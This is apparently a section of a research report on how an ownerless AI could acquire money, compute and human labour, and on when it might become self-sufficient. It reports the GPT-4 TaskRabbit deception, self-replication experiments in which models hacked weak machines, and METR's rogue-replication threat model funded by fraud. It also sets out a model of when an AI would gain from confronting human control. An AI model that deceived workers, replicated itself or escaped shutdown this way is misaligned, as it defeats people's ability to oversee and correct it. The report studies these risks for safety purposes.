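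Legal scholars have debated whether an AI could get around this by controlling a company that has no human members. Shawn Bayern raised the possibility in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). A limited liability company (LLC) is an American form of business whose members can agree on almost any rules for how it makes decisions. Bayern argued that a founder could bind an LLC to follow a piece of software's decisions and then withdraw, which would leave the software in control of a legal person even though it is not one itself.

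Lynn LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), took the danger seriously and doubted that governments would prevent it, because states and countries compete for company registration fees and many of them ask little about who is in control. Matthew Scherer replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that Bayern had misread the statutes. Scherer argued that legislators wrote them for businesses that people own, and that courts would be unlikely to accept a business without an owner. The model law that many states follow dissolves a company after 90 days without members, and the two sides disagree about whether the company's founder can set that rule aside.

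The dispute may matter less than it seems, because an ordinary company with a human owner would serve the AI nearly as well. If the owner always follows the AI's advice, the company can open accounts and sign leases under existing law. The law does not forbid this arrangement, but it is weaker than ownership because the AI would depend on the owner's continued cooperation.

Several American states have passed laws against legal personhood for AI. A 2022 Idaho law denies personhood to artificial intelligence, along with animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood. Under these laws, an AI cannot own a company's assets in its own name, but a company can still take instructions from an AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in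 2025 would also prevent AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors or managers.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein defend the opposite policy in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), which is to let AIs hold property and enforce contracts. They argue that an AI with no rights has little to gain from peaceful dealings with people, since anyone can take what it has earned. Those rights would give it a lawful way to pursue its goals and something to lose by fighting. But they would also let a patient AI become very rich without breaking any law.

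AI agents are getting more practical access to money, whatever their legal standing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* examined more than 1,000 public interfaces that connect AI systems to financial tools. Earlier interfaces mostly let agents read and analyse data, but between December 2024 and July 2025 a growing share of new ones let them carry out transactions, such as transferring assets.

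### Growth from a small sum

Even a small amount of money can become a large one if it grows fast enough. If a sum grows at a constant monthly rate g, the number of months n that it takes to rise from K₀ to K is:

n = ln(K / K₀) / ln(1 + g)

Suppose an AI starts with $1,000 and wants $1 million. It would need about six years if its money grew by 10 per cent a month, or about 10 months if its money doubled every month. Both rates are illustrative and very high. In a year, growth of 10 per cent a month more than triples a sum, and monthly doubling multiplies it by 4,096.

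The formula leaves out the size of the market. An AI that kept doubling its money would have $1 billion after 20 months and $1 trillion after 30, but no single business has enough customers to sustain that growth. A method that turns $1,000 into $2,000 may not turn $1 million into $2 million. Competitors also copy whatever works, and they can rent equally capable AI systems to do it. Large and fast-growing accounts attract scrutiny from banks and tax authorities, especially when nobody can explain who owns them.

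Running costs matter most at the beginning. If the AI pays a fixed cost C each month, its money changes like this:

Kₙ₊₁ = (1 + g)Kₙ − C

The sum grows only if the AI starts with more than C / g. At 10 per cent a month, $1,000 earns $100 in the first month. An AI that costs $150 a month to run would need $1,500 to break even. With $1,000, it would run out of money in about a year, while with $2,000 its money would keep growing. A small difference in running costs or starting capital can therefore determine whether the AI's money grows or runs out, and an AI without legal standing cannot easily borrow to cover the gap.

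### What happened when AI systems ran businesses

Much of the evidence about actual rates of return comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests whether AI systems can run businesses without human decision-makers. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500, runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, and is scored on its final bank balance. The best model on the 2026 leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, finished with an average of $15,515 over five runs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came second with $11,182. GPT-6 Astra multiplied its money about 31 times, equivalent to growth of roughly 33 per cent a month.

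That rate is well above the 10 per cent in the example, but the suppliers and customers are simulated and the business is simple. The test mainly measures whether a model can stay organised over a long period, which early models often could not do. In Andon Labs' first version, one of them acted as if criminals had got into its bank account and tried to report this to the FBI.

Results with real customers have been worse. In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a modified version of Claude called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes its instructions, which told the model that it owned the vending machine, should make a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes and exchange messages with customers. Claudius lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten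 cubes at a substantial loss, and for a while it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

Newer models and better tools made the shop profitable in the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that legal problems and manipulation by customers remained. The AI was once ready to agree in advance on a fixed price for a large quantity of onions, a kind of contract that American law has banned since 1958. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* persuaded a similar machine to give away its entire stock, and the machine went bankrupt.

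In April 2026 Andon Labs moved on to a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Fortune (2026) reports that a lead agent acts as chief executive and has other agents handle purchasing, logistics and messages to customers, while human employees do the physical work.

The San Francisco shop Andon Market illustrates the difference between running a business and owning one. A page on its website lists its AI manager, Luna, as "Owner" and calls the shop the city's first AI-owned boutique. But Andon Labs signed the three-year lease, blooloop reports, and Luna told Sherwood News that Andon Labs handles all the computing and back-end systems. Luna chose the products, prices, opening hours and décor, but when it recommended dismissing an employee, people reviewed the decision and carried it out. Slashdot's account, based on a visit in September 2026, describes a shop with no customers that was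 losing money fast.

Mona, an agent built on Google's Gemini, manages the café. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that it handled some early tasks competently, arranging the electricity and internet, opening accounts with wholesalers and obtaining a permit for outdoor seating. But it also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered so late that the staff had to take sandwiches off the menu. Andon Labs blamed the model's limited memory, since Mona seemed to forget earlier orders once they dropped out of the text it could see.

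Within about a month, the café had sold $5,700 worth of goods and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, some of it on one-off setup costs. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, found in November that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many of those days, Mona's running costs equalled or exceeded the café's takings. This is the case in the growth example where C is too large, even before counting rent or wages.

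A café is a hard place to test an AI because premises and staff account for so much of the cost. In the newest trial, described in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), the AI systems chose their own businesses. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. Every business had an American bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting and email. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and selling anything a customer could get just by asking a chatbot, and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours.

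All 15 businesses lost money, and together they made only 12 sales. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists the results for each one. Claude's five businesses accounted for 11 of the sales:

| Claude's business | Sales | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Santa Picked Up | 4 | −$177 |
| Rescheck Desk | 4 | −$134 |
| Same Day Funeral Programs | 2 | −$503 |
| Translated by Tomorrow | 1 | −$104 |
| Tacky & Bright | 0 | −$95 |

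Claude lost an average of $203 per business. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, losing $89 per business without selling anything. It had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable. Andon Labs attributed that conclusion more to pessimism than to data.

Few human founders would have made a profit in 77 hours either, so these losses are weak evidence about what the same models could do in a year. The trial shows that current models can set up a working business without help and find paying customers within days, though finding enough of them is harder. Andon Labs supplied the bank accounts, the legal identity and the starting capital, all of which an AI starting with nothing would lack. The trials are also little guide to how an AI would do in work that models already do well, such as programming, which needs no premises and can be delivered entirely online.

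### The falling cost of running an AI

The cost of running an AI is the fastest-changing part of the example. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an article for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. They found that it had fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions for an average of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for four hundredths of a cent a question, a 725-fold drop.

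If that rate applied to the AI in the example, its running costs would fall from $150 a month to under $12 after a year. The amount it needs to break even would fall from $1,500 to about $115, so the $1,000 that would otherwise have run out would be more than enough.

The calculation is only a rough estimate. The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by about 75-fold a year, and the fall slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall than Epoch AI does, between 5-fold and 10-fold a year. Roodman and Bye also warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. A long job includes failed attempts and checking, and Mona's bills came from running a café all day rather than answering exam questions.

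Cheaper compute also helps the AI's competitors, so the AI's income may fall along with its costs. It keeps the full benefit only if its earnings do not depend on the price of cognitive work, or if it needs the compute for its own purposes. Lower running costs help a copy without an owner survive more than they help it get rich.

### Tests of autonomous replication

A copy without an owner also has to find a machine to run on. The UK AI Security Institute built a set of tests called RepliBench to measure the skills an AI system needs for autonomous replication, which means creating or maintaining copies of itself without human help. The tests cover obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtaining computing power, installing a copy on it, and keeping that copy running. Some tasks are simplified versions of passing a bank's identity checks or buying computing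 time from a cloud provider.

The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on the 11 tasks the institute used to track progress. By summer 2025, two leading models exceeded 60 per cent. They did best at obtaining money and compute and were weaker at installing copies and keeping them running. A model can therefore have a high average and still fail at one step that would end the whole attempt. A model with an independent 60 per cent chance of success at each of four stages completes all four about 13 per cent of the time.

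RepliBench scores these skills separately, so Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, an AI-safety organisation, tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They instructed models to break into a computer and set up a working copy of an AI there. The researchers deliberately made the targets weak, each with a single known flaw and no defences, and supplied hardware able to run the copy. An attempt counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The Claude and GPT models could not copy their own weights, which their developers keep on company servers, so they installed an openly available model, Qwen3.5, instead.

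| Model | Released | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

These rates exclude attempts in which the model refused, and GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 cases. Open models also copied themselves. Qwen3.6-27B, which is small enough to run on one data-centre chip, did so in 33 per cent of its attempts. In another experiment, the researchers started it once and left it alone. It copied itself across three more machines on different continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each copy setting up the next.

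Claude's success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months, and several generations of stronger models have followed. The remaining doubt is mostly about how well the test conditions match real ones. Real companies install defences and notice strange activity, and computers with suitable chips are much rarer than computers with weak security. An intruder also doesn't own the machine, so the rightful operator can reclaim it once somebody notices. Air and colleagues measured whether the models could copy an AI when told to, not whether they would do so on their own initiative.

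The evidence is mixed on whether models try to replicate spontaneously. The UK AI Security Institute reported no sign of them doing so. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested agents in two situations where copying would be useful. More than half of the models tested made copies when they had to cope with a heavy workload, but many never managed to replicate when they faced termination. Starting more copies can be a legitimate way for an agent to manage a busy service, so the workload result is clearer evidence of poor restraint than of a wish to escape.

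AI companies disagree with some safety researchers about how much weight to give replication. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic at first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards but removed it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a category for further research, so a model's ability to replicate no longer holds back its release.

### METR's model of AI copies without an owner

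*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), published by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes how such copies might multiply. In its scenario, a model's weights first leave its developer's control, for example because someone steals or publishes them. Some copies then run without human supervision and earn more than their hardware costs. They spend the surplus on more copies and spread across many machines so that the population survives the loss of any one.

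METR found no decisive barrier to ownerless AI copies growing until they could do the work of thousands or millions of people. It accepted that the copies would have trouble renting the best data centres, because they would not be legitimate businesses, but thought they could use consumer-grade hardware instead. To show how much money might be available, it estimated that 5 per cent of the current proceeds of one kind of email fraud against companies would be hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

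As a rough calculation, suppose that the population earns $200 million a year and can rent the equivalent of an H100 chip for $2 an hour. Running one chip nonstop for a year costs about $17,500, so the income would rent about 11,400 chips, less than 0.1 per cent of the world's stock. If half an hour on a chip does the work of one expert hour, as Milkweed estimated, those chips would do the work of about 90,000 full-time employees. A 13-fold fall in costs would raise the number to more than a million. On these assumptions, a modest criminal income would be enough to reach METR's lower figure, but reaching its upper figure would require cheaper compute or a much larger income.

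Income is the weakest of these assumptions. METR's illustration assumes that AI could take a share of the fraud market, although human criminals would compete for it and companies would improve their defences as losses grew. The *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a variation on the *AI 2027* scenario, describes a fictional future with about 100,000 ownerless AI copies by November 2026 and a million in early 2027.

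A population of this size would also be small compared with the number of AI systems working for people. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on the most capable models. Those agents could do the same legal work as ownerless copies without having to hide, and they would have better chips and the backing of legitimate companies. An ownerless copy would have to accept lower pay, turn to crime, or find somebody willing to do business on its behalf.

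## Human workers in place of a body, and how long they would be needed

An AI with an income and a machine to run on would still have no body, so it could not carry a parcel, replace a failed chip or mend a power line itself. Safety campaigners have often warned that AI models could pay people to act for them, as the news site Semafor reported in February 2026. This is the usual reply to the many people who conclude that software can do little in the physical world.

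Powerful people also rely on others to do physical work for them. An AI's lack of a body therefore matters less than whether people would follow its instructions, what they would want in return, and how long it would need them.

### Four ways of obtaining labour

Carlsmith lists four ways an AI could obtain human labour: payment, promises, persuasion and coercion. Which of them it could use depends on its starting position.

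Payment is the most ordinary way to recruit workers, and Carlsmith points out that some people will also do illegal work for money. An agent using its owner's accounts could pay from the first day, whereas a copy without an owner would first have to earn the money and find a way to send it. An AI could promise wealth, power, health or happiness without having any money. But the worker has to believe that the AI can keep the promise, and nobody can sue software for breaking one.

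Persuasion includes deception, content designed to influence a particular audience, and moral or ideological appeals. Apart from promises, it is the only method open to a system that just answers questions. Researchers have run experiments to measure how well AI persuades people. Coercion, through physical threats or blackmail, requires something to threaten people with, which an AI without power mostly lacks. It also gives the victim a good reason to go to the police.

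How much human labour the AI would need depends on how automated the economy is. Carlsmith expects automated factories, vehicles and laboratories to be much easier for an AI to control than ones that need human workers, and thinks there may be many more automated ones by the time such an AI exists.

### The GPT-4 test of 2023

The best-known case of an AI hiring somebody became public in 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. ARC Evals, the evaluation team that later became METR, had tested whether the model could get a person to help it past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to tell people from programs. ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* describes how much of the test the researchers had arranged.

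The researchers told the model to hire a worker on TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, who would open an account for it with a puzzle-solving service. They supplied the TaskRabbit account, a false name, an email address, a phone number and a debit card with $250 on it. A researcher also operated the browser, clicking and typing as the model directed and describing each page to it in text.

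GPT-4 wrote the job description, offered $20 and chose a worker, who quickly opened the account. The model then got stuck on another puzzle, which it needed to solve to log in. It proposed passing the puzzle to another copy of itself, so the researcher replaced that step with one that sent it back to the worker. The worker solved the puzzle, but a second one appeared, and the worker asked whether the customer was a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal this, then replied that it had a vision impairment. The researchers had provided the false name, but the model came up with the excuse itself. By the time the model had left a five-star review and a 10 per cent tip, the second puzzle had expired, and the researcher ended the test.

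The test's more lasting result is that a worker who suspected the customer was a machine accepted a weak explanation and carried on with a small paid job. The test is much weaker evidence that GPT-4 could have found, paid and managed a worker unaided. In August 2023, ARC Evals published a study of 12 tasks in which nobody helped the agents when they got stuck, and agents built on GPT-4 and Claude could complete only the easiest. Agents now do most of what the researchers did by hand in the first test. Those running Andon Labs' shop and café open accounts, order supplies and send instructions to human staff.

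### RentAHuman

In February 2026 the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder, Patricia Tani, launched RentAHuman, a website to make this kind of hiring routine, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). An AI agent connected to the site can search for people by skill, location and price, post a job, and pay when the work is done. In March the homepage read "AI can't touch grass. You can," according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* (2026).

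People signed up in large numbers. Liteplo's founder profile in *RentAHuman*, a page on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, claims 500,000 users and monthly recurring revenue of $20,000 within two weeks, which is about four cents per user a month. *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a legal commentary published by JURIST in July, gives the platform's count as more than 776,000. By December, RentAHuman's homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, claimed more than 787,000 profiles, so growth had almost stopped.

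Jobs were much scarcer than workers. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) reports 303 listings on 20 February, when the site claimed 539,000 registered workers. Of these listings, 37 were marked "completed", but 35 of those showed none of their places filled. A requester can close a job without hiring anybody, so the number of completed listings overstates the work done. Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human* describes a $40 parcel pickup in San Francisco that drew 30 applicants but was still not done after two days.

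The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that Reece Rogers of *WIRED* offered his services to AI agents for two days and earned nothing. No agent contacted him, even at $5 an hour, so he began applying for jobs himself. He got no answer about one that paid $10 for listening to a podcast and posting about it. An agent called Adi then offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic on behalf of an AI start-up. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and emailed him as well. An AI can easily pester a worker like this, but Rogers found it off-putting.

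Humans do most of the hiring. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined 779 job listings as they stood on 31 May, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Of these, 676 (87 per cent) were labelled as coming from humans, 72 from agents or bots and 31 from "other". The 72 came from only 20 displayed names, and requesters had already cancelled 404 of the 779. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 32.7 per cent of the February listings had arrived through software connections rather than the website. The two figures measure different things, since a person can post through a software connection and an agent can operate a web page, and neither shows who decided that the job needed doing.

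Liteplo told Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, that people who run or use agents post most of the listings. One of them, the Hungarian artist Peter Weiler, paid someone $70 to stand in central Budapest for two hours with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job." In Porto, someone accepted €9 to walk slowly in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and film it; the listing gave no reason. Other jobs have been more practical. For example, Semafor mentions an agent that was helping to run a convention, noticed the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more.

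RentAHuman is therefore weak evidence that AI agents already direct much human labour, but better evidence that they could find people to work for them. Signing up is free and carries no obligation, but the hundreds of thousands of people who did so were at least curious about working for a machine, and some did odd jobs without learning the purpose. The site had too few customers, human or AI, with money to spend.

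### Checking the work

Like an employer in another city, an AI cannot easily tell whether a physical task has been done, because it can learn the result only through a camera, a sensor or a person. Digital work is easier to check. For example, GPT-4 tested its new account by trying to log in.

YeckehZaare's study suggests how requesters try to solve this. Of the 779 listings, 58 per cent required written confirmation, 37 per cent a photograph, 31 per cent proof of the worker's identity and 27 per cent a video. About a fifth required work, availability or evidence more than once. Listings with agent or bot labels involved physical action more often than those with human labels (75 against 45 per cent), and also photographs (57 against 35 per cent), but 20 names are too few to establish a general difference.

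An AI could use a photograph to confirm that a parcel is on a doorstep, but not that a weld will hold or that a technician followed a laboratory procedure. It could pay a second person to inspect the work, but that would add to the cost, and the AI would still have to trust someone's report.

Undetected mistakes do far more damage than detected ones. Suppose a project has 20 jobs and each hired stranger has a 90 per cent chance of doing the job properly. If the AI can recognise every failure and hire again, it will pay for about 22 jobs on average and finish the project. If it cannot recognise failures until the end, the chance that all 20 jobs are right is only about 12 per cent. Hired strangers are therefore most useful for separate tasks whose results the AI can check by camera. Most tasks on RentAHuman are of this kind.

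### Workers who refuse or report

People also ask questions and change their minds. Rogers could walk away from Adi's offer, and a worker who suspects something criminal can tell the police. Secrecy becomes harder to keep as the workforce grows. If each of n workers has an independent probability q of reporting the project, the probability that nobody does is:

(1 − q)ⁿ

If each worker has a 1 per cent chance of reporting the project, the chance that it stays secret is about 90 per cent with ten workers, 37 per cent with 100, and close to zero with 1,000. Workers who each see only a small part of a project are less likely to recognise its purpose, but they are less able to notice mistakes or coordinate with one another. A report may also have no effect if the person who receives it does not believe it or does not know whom to stop.

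The calculation applies only to projects that people would object to. Staff at an ordinary business with an AI manager have nothing to report, and Carlsmith notes that a misaligned system's main route to power could rely heavily on peaceful means such as selling useful goods and services. An AI that kept to lawful work could employ thousands of people openly, but it would have to avoid asking them for anything that revealed a different purpose, at least until it needed them less.

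An AGI that employs people openly faces the problems of legal standing and access to banks again. RentAHuman pays workers through ordinary cards and bank transfers, and it told a JURIST commentator who registered from Iran that paid jobs were unavailable there. The companies that handle the money can thus exclude whole groups of people, and could also refuse an employer they find suspicious.

### Projects that need skilled teams

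Larger projects in science and manufacturing need specialists as well as equipment that is hard to hide. Specialists have usually trained for years, and many would want to know who their employer was and what the work was for. RentAHuman's jobs, by contrast, are basic. Liteplo told Pérez Colomé that this was because the company was concentrating on tasks anyone could do, although some customers also wanted photography, security audits or software testing.

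Better instructions could narrow the gap. Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. In a September 2025 podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he said a superintelligence could hire people who knew nothing about construction and coach them through every step. It would watch through their phones and tell them where each part went. He calls such a worker a "moist robot". Live video would also let the AI catch mistakes as they happened.

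His scenario, however, gives the AI the backing of a very wealthy company, which pays millions of people to work in special economic zones. An AI that started without money could coach only a few. Close supervision might also change the workers' legal status. According to JURIST's commentary, the more exactly software specifies a task, the stronger the case that the worker is an employee, whose employer owes duties such as paying the minimum wage. Phone coaching also passes on only knowledge the AI already has, and cannot give workers the strength, manual skill or professional licence they lack.

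### Self-sufficient AI

An AGI without a body could rely on hired workers for physical tasks only while there are people to hire. It would no longer need them once AI was self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems and machines could maintain and expand themselves without human labour. In *Self-sufficient AI*, published in January, Cotra (2026) proposed this as a clearer milestone than AGI and thought it plausible within five to ten years.

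Her test is to imagine that a plague kills everyone. The machines would have to keep the power stations running and repair whatever broke. To grow, they would eventually have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon and make new chips. Autonomous replication requires much less. In Palisade Research's experiment, an AI copied itself across continents, but it ran on computers that people had built and powered, and nothing in the experiment could have replaced them when they wore out.

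In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 exchange in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree widely about when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra, now at METR, thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 per cent.

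Lee points to how slowly useful machines have spread. Six years before the exchange, he visited a university where Starship's delivery robots were bringing people lunch, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots are still not everywhere, even though they needed no major breakthrough. Waymo's self-driving software could handle about 99 per cent of cases ten years ago, and the remaining 1 per cent took much longer than people expected.

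Cotra expects software and machinery to progress in parallel, with much more intelligent AI speeding up both. Past robots were developed without that help, so Lee's examples may be a poor guide if she is right about AI. They are a better guide to delays that intelligence does not remove, such as building factories and waiting for regulators.

### Robot hands and repairs

Factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but the robots are not very useful yet. Cotra thinks their main weakness is their "brains", as it was for self-driving cars. If so, better AI could make existing bodies much more useful.

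Lee thinks robot bodies are a serious problem too. A human hand has many touch sensors, moves precisely in many directions and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. Dancing looks more impressive but is easier for a robot. Clara Collier, who moderated the exchange, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers do not yet have the sensors to record what a hand feels, so they lack the data to train a robot on it. Others reply that robots could use different sensors, just as self-driving cars make up for imperfect cameras with radar and lidar.

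Durability may be harder to achieve than dexterity. Lee contrasts a human body, which can work for decades and heals its own cuts, with a prototype robot that runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days. A robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor costs too much to replace a worker. In a self-sufficient system, other robots would have to do those repairs and make the spare parts.

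The number of robots matters as much as their quality. Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoids this year and double their output every year. In ten years they will have made about 10 million. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, so this might be enough. Lee has in mind 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots, and the factories would not reach even the lower figure until the fourteenth year. If each robot lasted only a year, about 5 million would be working after ten years.

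Output might also grow faster than that. Kokotajlo suggests that a company with superintelligent AI could convert car factories to build robots, since they already make millions of vehicles a year from similar parts. He notes that grass doubles in a few weeks using sunlight and water, so a robot economy could grow as fast without violating the laws of physics. This comparison sets an upper limit on growth but doesn't show how close anyone could come to it.

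Humanoid robots may not be the only way to replace human workers. Cotra thinks a superintelligence might develop small self-replicating machines that borrow from biology, with people and robots doing the laboratory work. Lee accepts that a clever enough AI would probably find a way to do something like this, but compares the task to building a real bird. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some respects, yet engineers are nowhere near making a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. The self-replicating machines might take decades to develop.

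### Tacit knowledge in chip factories

Some of the knowledge that keeps machines running exists only in people's heads. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but their machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know small details about particular machines, such as which settings prevent a certain fault, and an AI trained on the written record would not know most of these details.

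Cotra replies that companies would train AI on this knowledge because automating the work would be profitable. She also argues that a sufficiently general AI could learn as people do, by reading the manuals, doing the job badly at first and improving through trial and error.

Lee and Cotra disagree about how strong the financial incentive to automate is. Lee suspects that chip factories have already automated most of their routine work and mainly need people when something goes wrong, so replacing them might save wages without producing many more chips. Cotra answers that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, can supply, and that automation would make it easier to build more factories. Her argument is most convincing for chip-making because, as Collier pointed out, the many industries further up the supply chain have less reason to train AI on each of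 their specialised jobs. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do those jobs, so her answer to the problem of tacit knowledge depends partly on the robots improving as she expects.

### Thousands of people or tens of millions?

AI becomes fully self-sufficient only after a long decline in the number of people it needs. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to keep the current AI population going. She also considers a milestone short of full self-sufficiency, at which the AI supplies all the expertise and a thousand unskilled people, wearing cameras and earpieces, do whatever the robots cannot.

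Lee agrees that something like this could come a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but thinks it would take tens of millions of people, though he does not know the exact number. Automation often covers 95 to 99 per cent of a job and leaves the rest to a person, who has to be on site. If a mine in Chile needs somebody for the last 1 per cent, a worker in Taiwan cannot do it. The same is true of logging, replacing cables on telephone poles and crawling under buildings to connect them.

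The number of workers an AI needs affects which of Carlsmith's four methods would be enough. Tens of millions of people already do this work for pay in the market, but an AI could hardly threaten or deceive that many into supporting it once they understood what it was doing. Cotra warns that once the number needed falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could provide all the human labour an AI takeover required. She wants researchers to map the whole process of producing and running AI, count the people at each stage, and track how the total changes.

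### Why extinction requires more than influence

An AI that killed everyone while it still needed them would soon lose its electricity, and later its hardware. Cotra therefore thinks AI would have to be self-sufficient to cause complete human extinction. This holds for an AI that has to keep running to achieve its goals, because its dependence on people gives it a reason for restraint. An AI that did not care about its own survival, or wrongly believed that it could manage alone, might still kill enormous numbers of people.

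An AI would not need to be self-sufficient to gain influence. Kings ruled while depending on farmers and soldiers, and an AI could come to control the decisions that shape civilisation while tens of millions of people kept its power stations and factories running. Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment: incapacitation, domination and disenfranchisement. An AI's dependence on human workers offers some protection against the first, since workers have to be well enough to work, but much less against the other two. Even if Lee is right that self-sufficiency is half a century away, an AI could gain substantial power long before then.

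Workers an AI depends on could in principle stop it by refusing to work. But an engineer at a power station also supplies homes and hospitals, and cannot easily cut off power only to the AI. A strike would work only if enough people knew what the AI was doing, agreed that it was dangerous and accepted the losses the strike would cause. Those losses would grow as people came to rely on AI themselves.

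### Dependence as a reason to cooperate

An AI that needs people also has something to lose by fighting them. Alexey Potapov of the SingularityNET Foundation makes one version of this argument in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy* (2026). He suggests that an AI could gradually build an industrial base away from Earth, rather than having to control the Earth to be secure, as many accounts of AI takeover assume. Machines do not need air or a mild climate, and Mars has water ice, carbon dioxide and many useful minerals. For a long time the AI would have to import precision parts and tools from Earth, so it would do better to trade with people than to attack them. Potapov thinks the project could take from several decades to a century or more.

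He builds on a model by Saklakov in which an AI can either accept human control or pay a one-off cost, C, to escape it. While it accepts control, people shut it down at each step with probability p. In a simplified version, with a reward of r at each step and a discount rate γ that sets the weight of later rewards, the two choices are worth:

Accepting control: r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

Confrontation: r / (1 − γ) − C

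If r is 1, γ is 0.99 and p is 1 per cent, accepting control is worth about 50 and confrontation is worth 100 − C, where C is the loss from confrontation. Confrontation is therefore better only if C is below about 50. Potapov argues that C would be high while the AI depended on Earth, because a conflict could cut off its chips, energy and spare parts. As its base grew, both C and the probability of shutdown, p, would fall. If p is 0.1 per cent, accepting control is worth about 91, and confrontation is better only if C is below about 9.

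In Potapov's account, the AI cooperates with people as a way to become independent, so a misaligned AI and a well-meaning one might behave alike for as long as both needed people. He does not claim that the AI would be benevolent or that cooperation solves the problem of misaligned goals. Each side would also struggle to make credible promises, because people could change their minds and shut the AI down, and the AI could not easily prove that it would keep its word once it was stronger.

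The argument does not depend on the space programme, since an AI that relies on people for any important input has a similar reason to avoid a fight. But the restraint could end with that reliance, much sooner than Potapov's timescale suggests. If machines became self-sufficient on Earth within Cotra's ten years, an AI would no longer need human labour but would still share the planet with people and compete with them for land and energy.

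Potapov expects the motives for conflict to fade as the AI becomes independent, because people could no longer shut it down and it would have less use for Earth's resources. In the simplified model, this is true once p reaches zero, because the AI then gains nothing from confrontation. But the AI's loss from confrontation could fall first. If it dropped to 5 while p was still 0.1 per cent, confrontation would again be worthwhile for the AI. On these assumptions, the risk of conflict would be greatest when the AI needed people much less but they could still switch it off.

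## Human trust: persuasion, attachment and deception

People might help an AI for wages, but also because its arguments convince them, its advice has served them well before, they are fond of it, or they do not realise what they are dealing with. An AI that starts with nothing would gain different things from each of these last four reasons, and some of them last much longer than others, though discussions of AI risk often call them all "manipulation".

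An AI can change someone's belief through conversation alone. That person may then vote, donate or campaign differently, but feels no obligation to the AI and may end up helping someone else who holds the same view.

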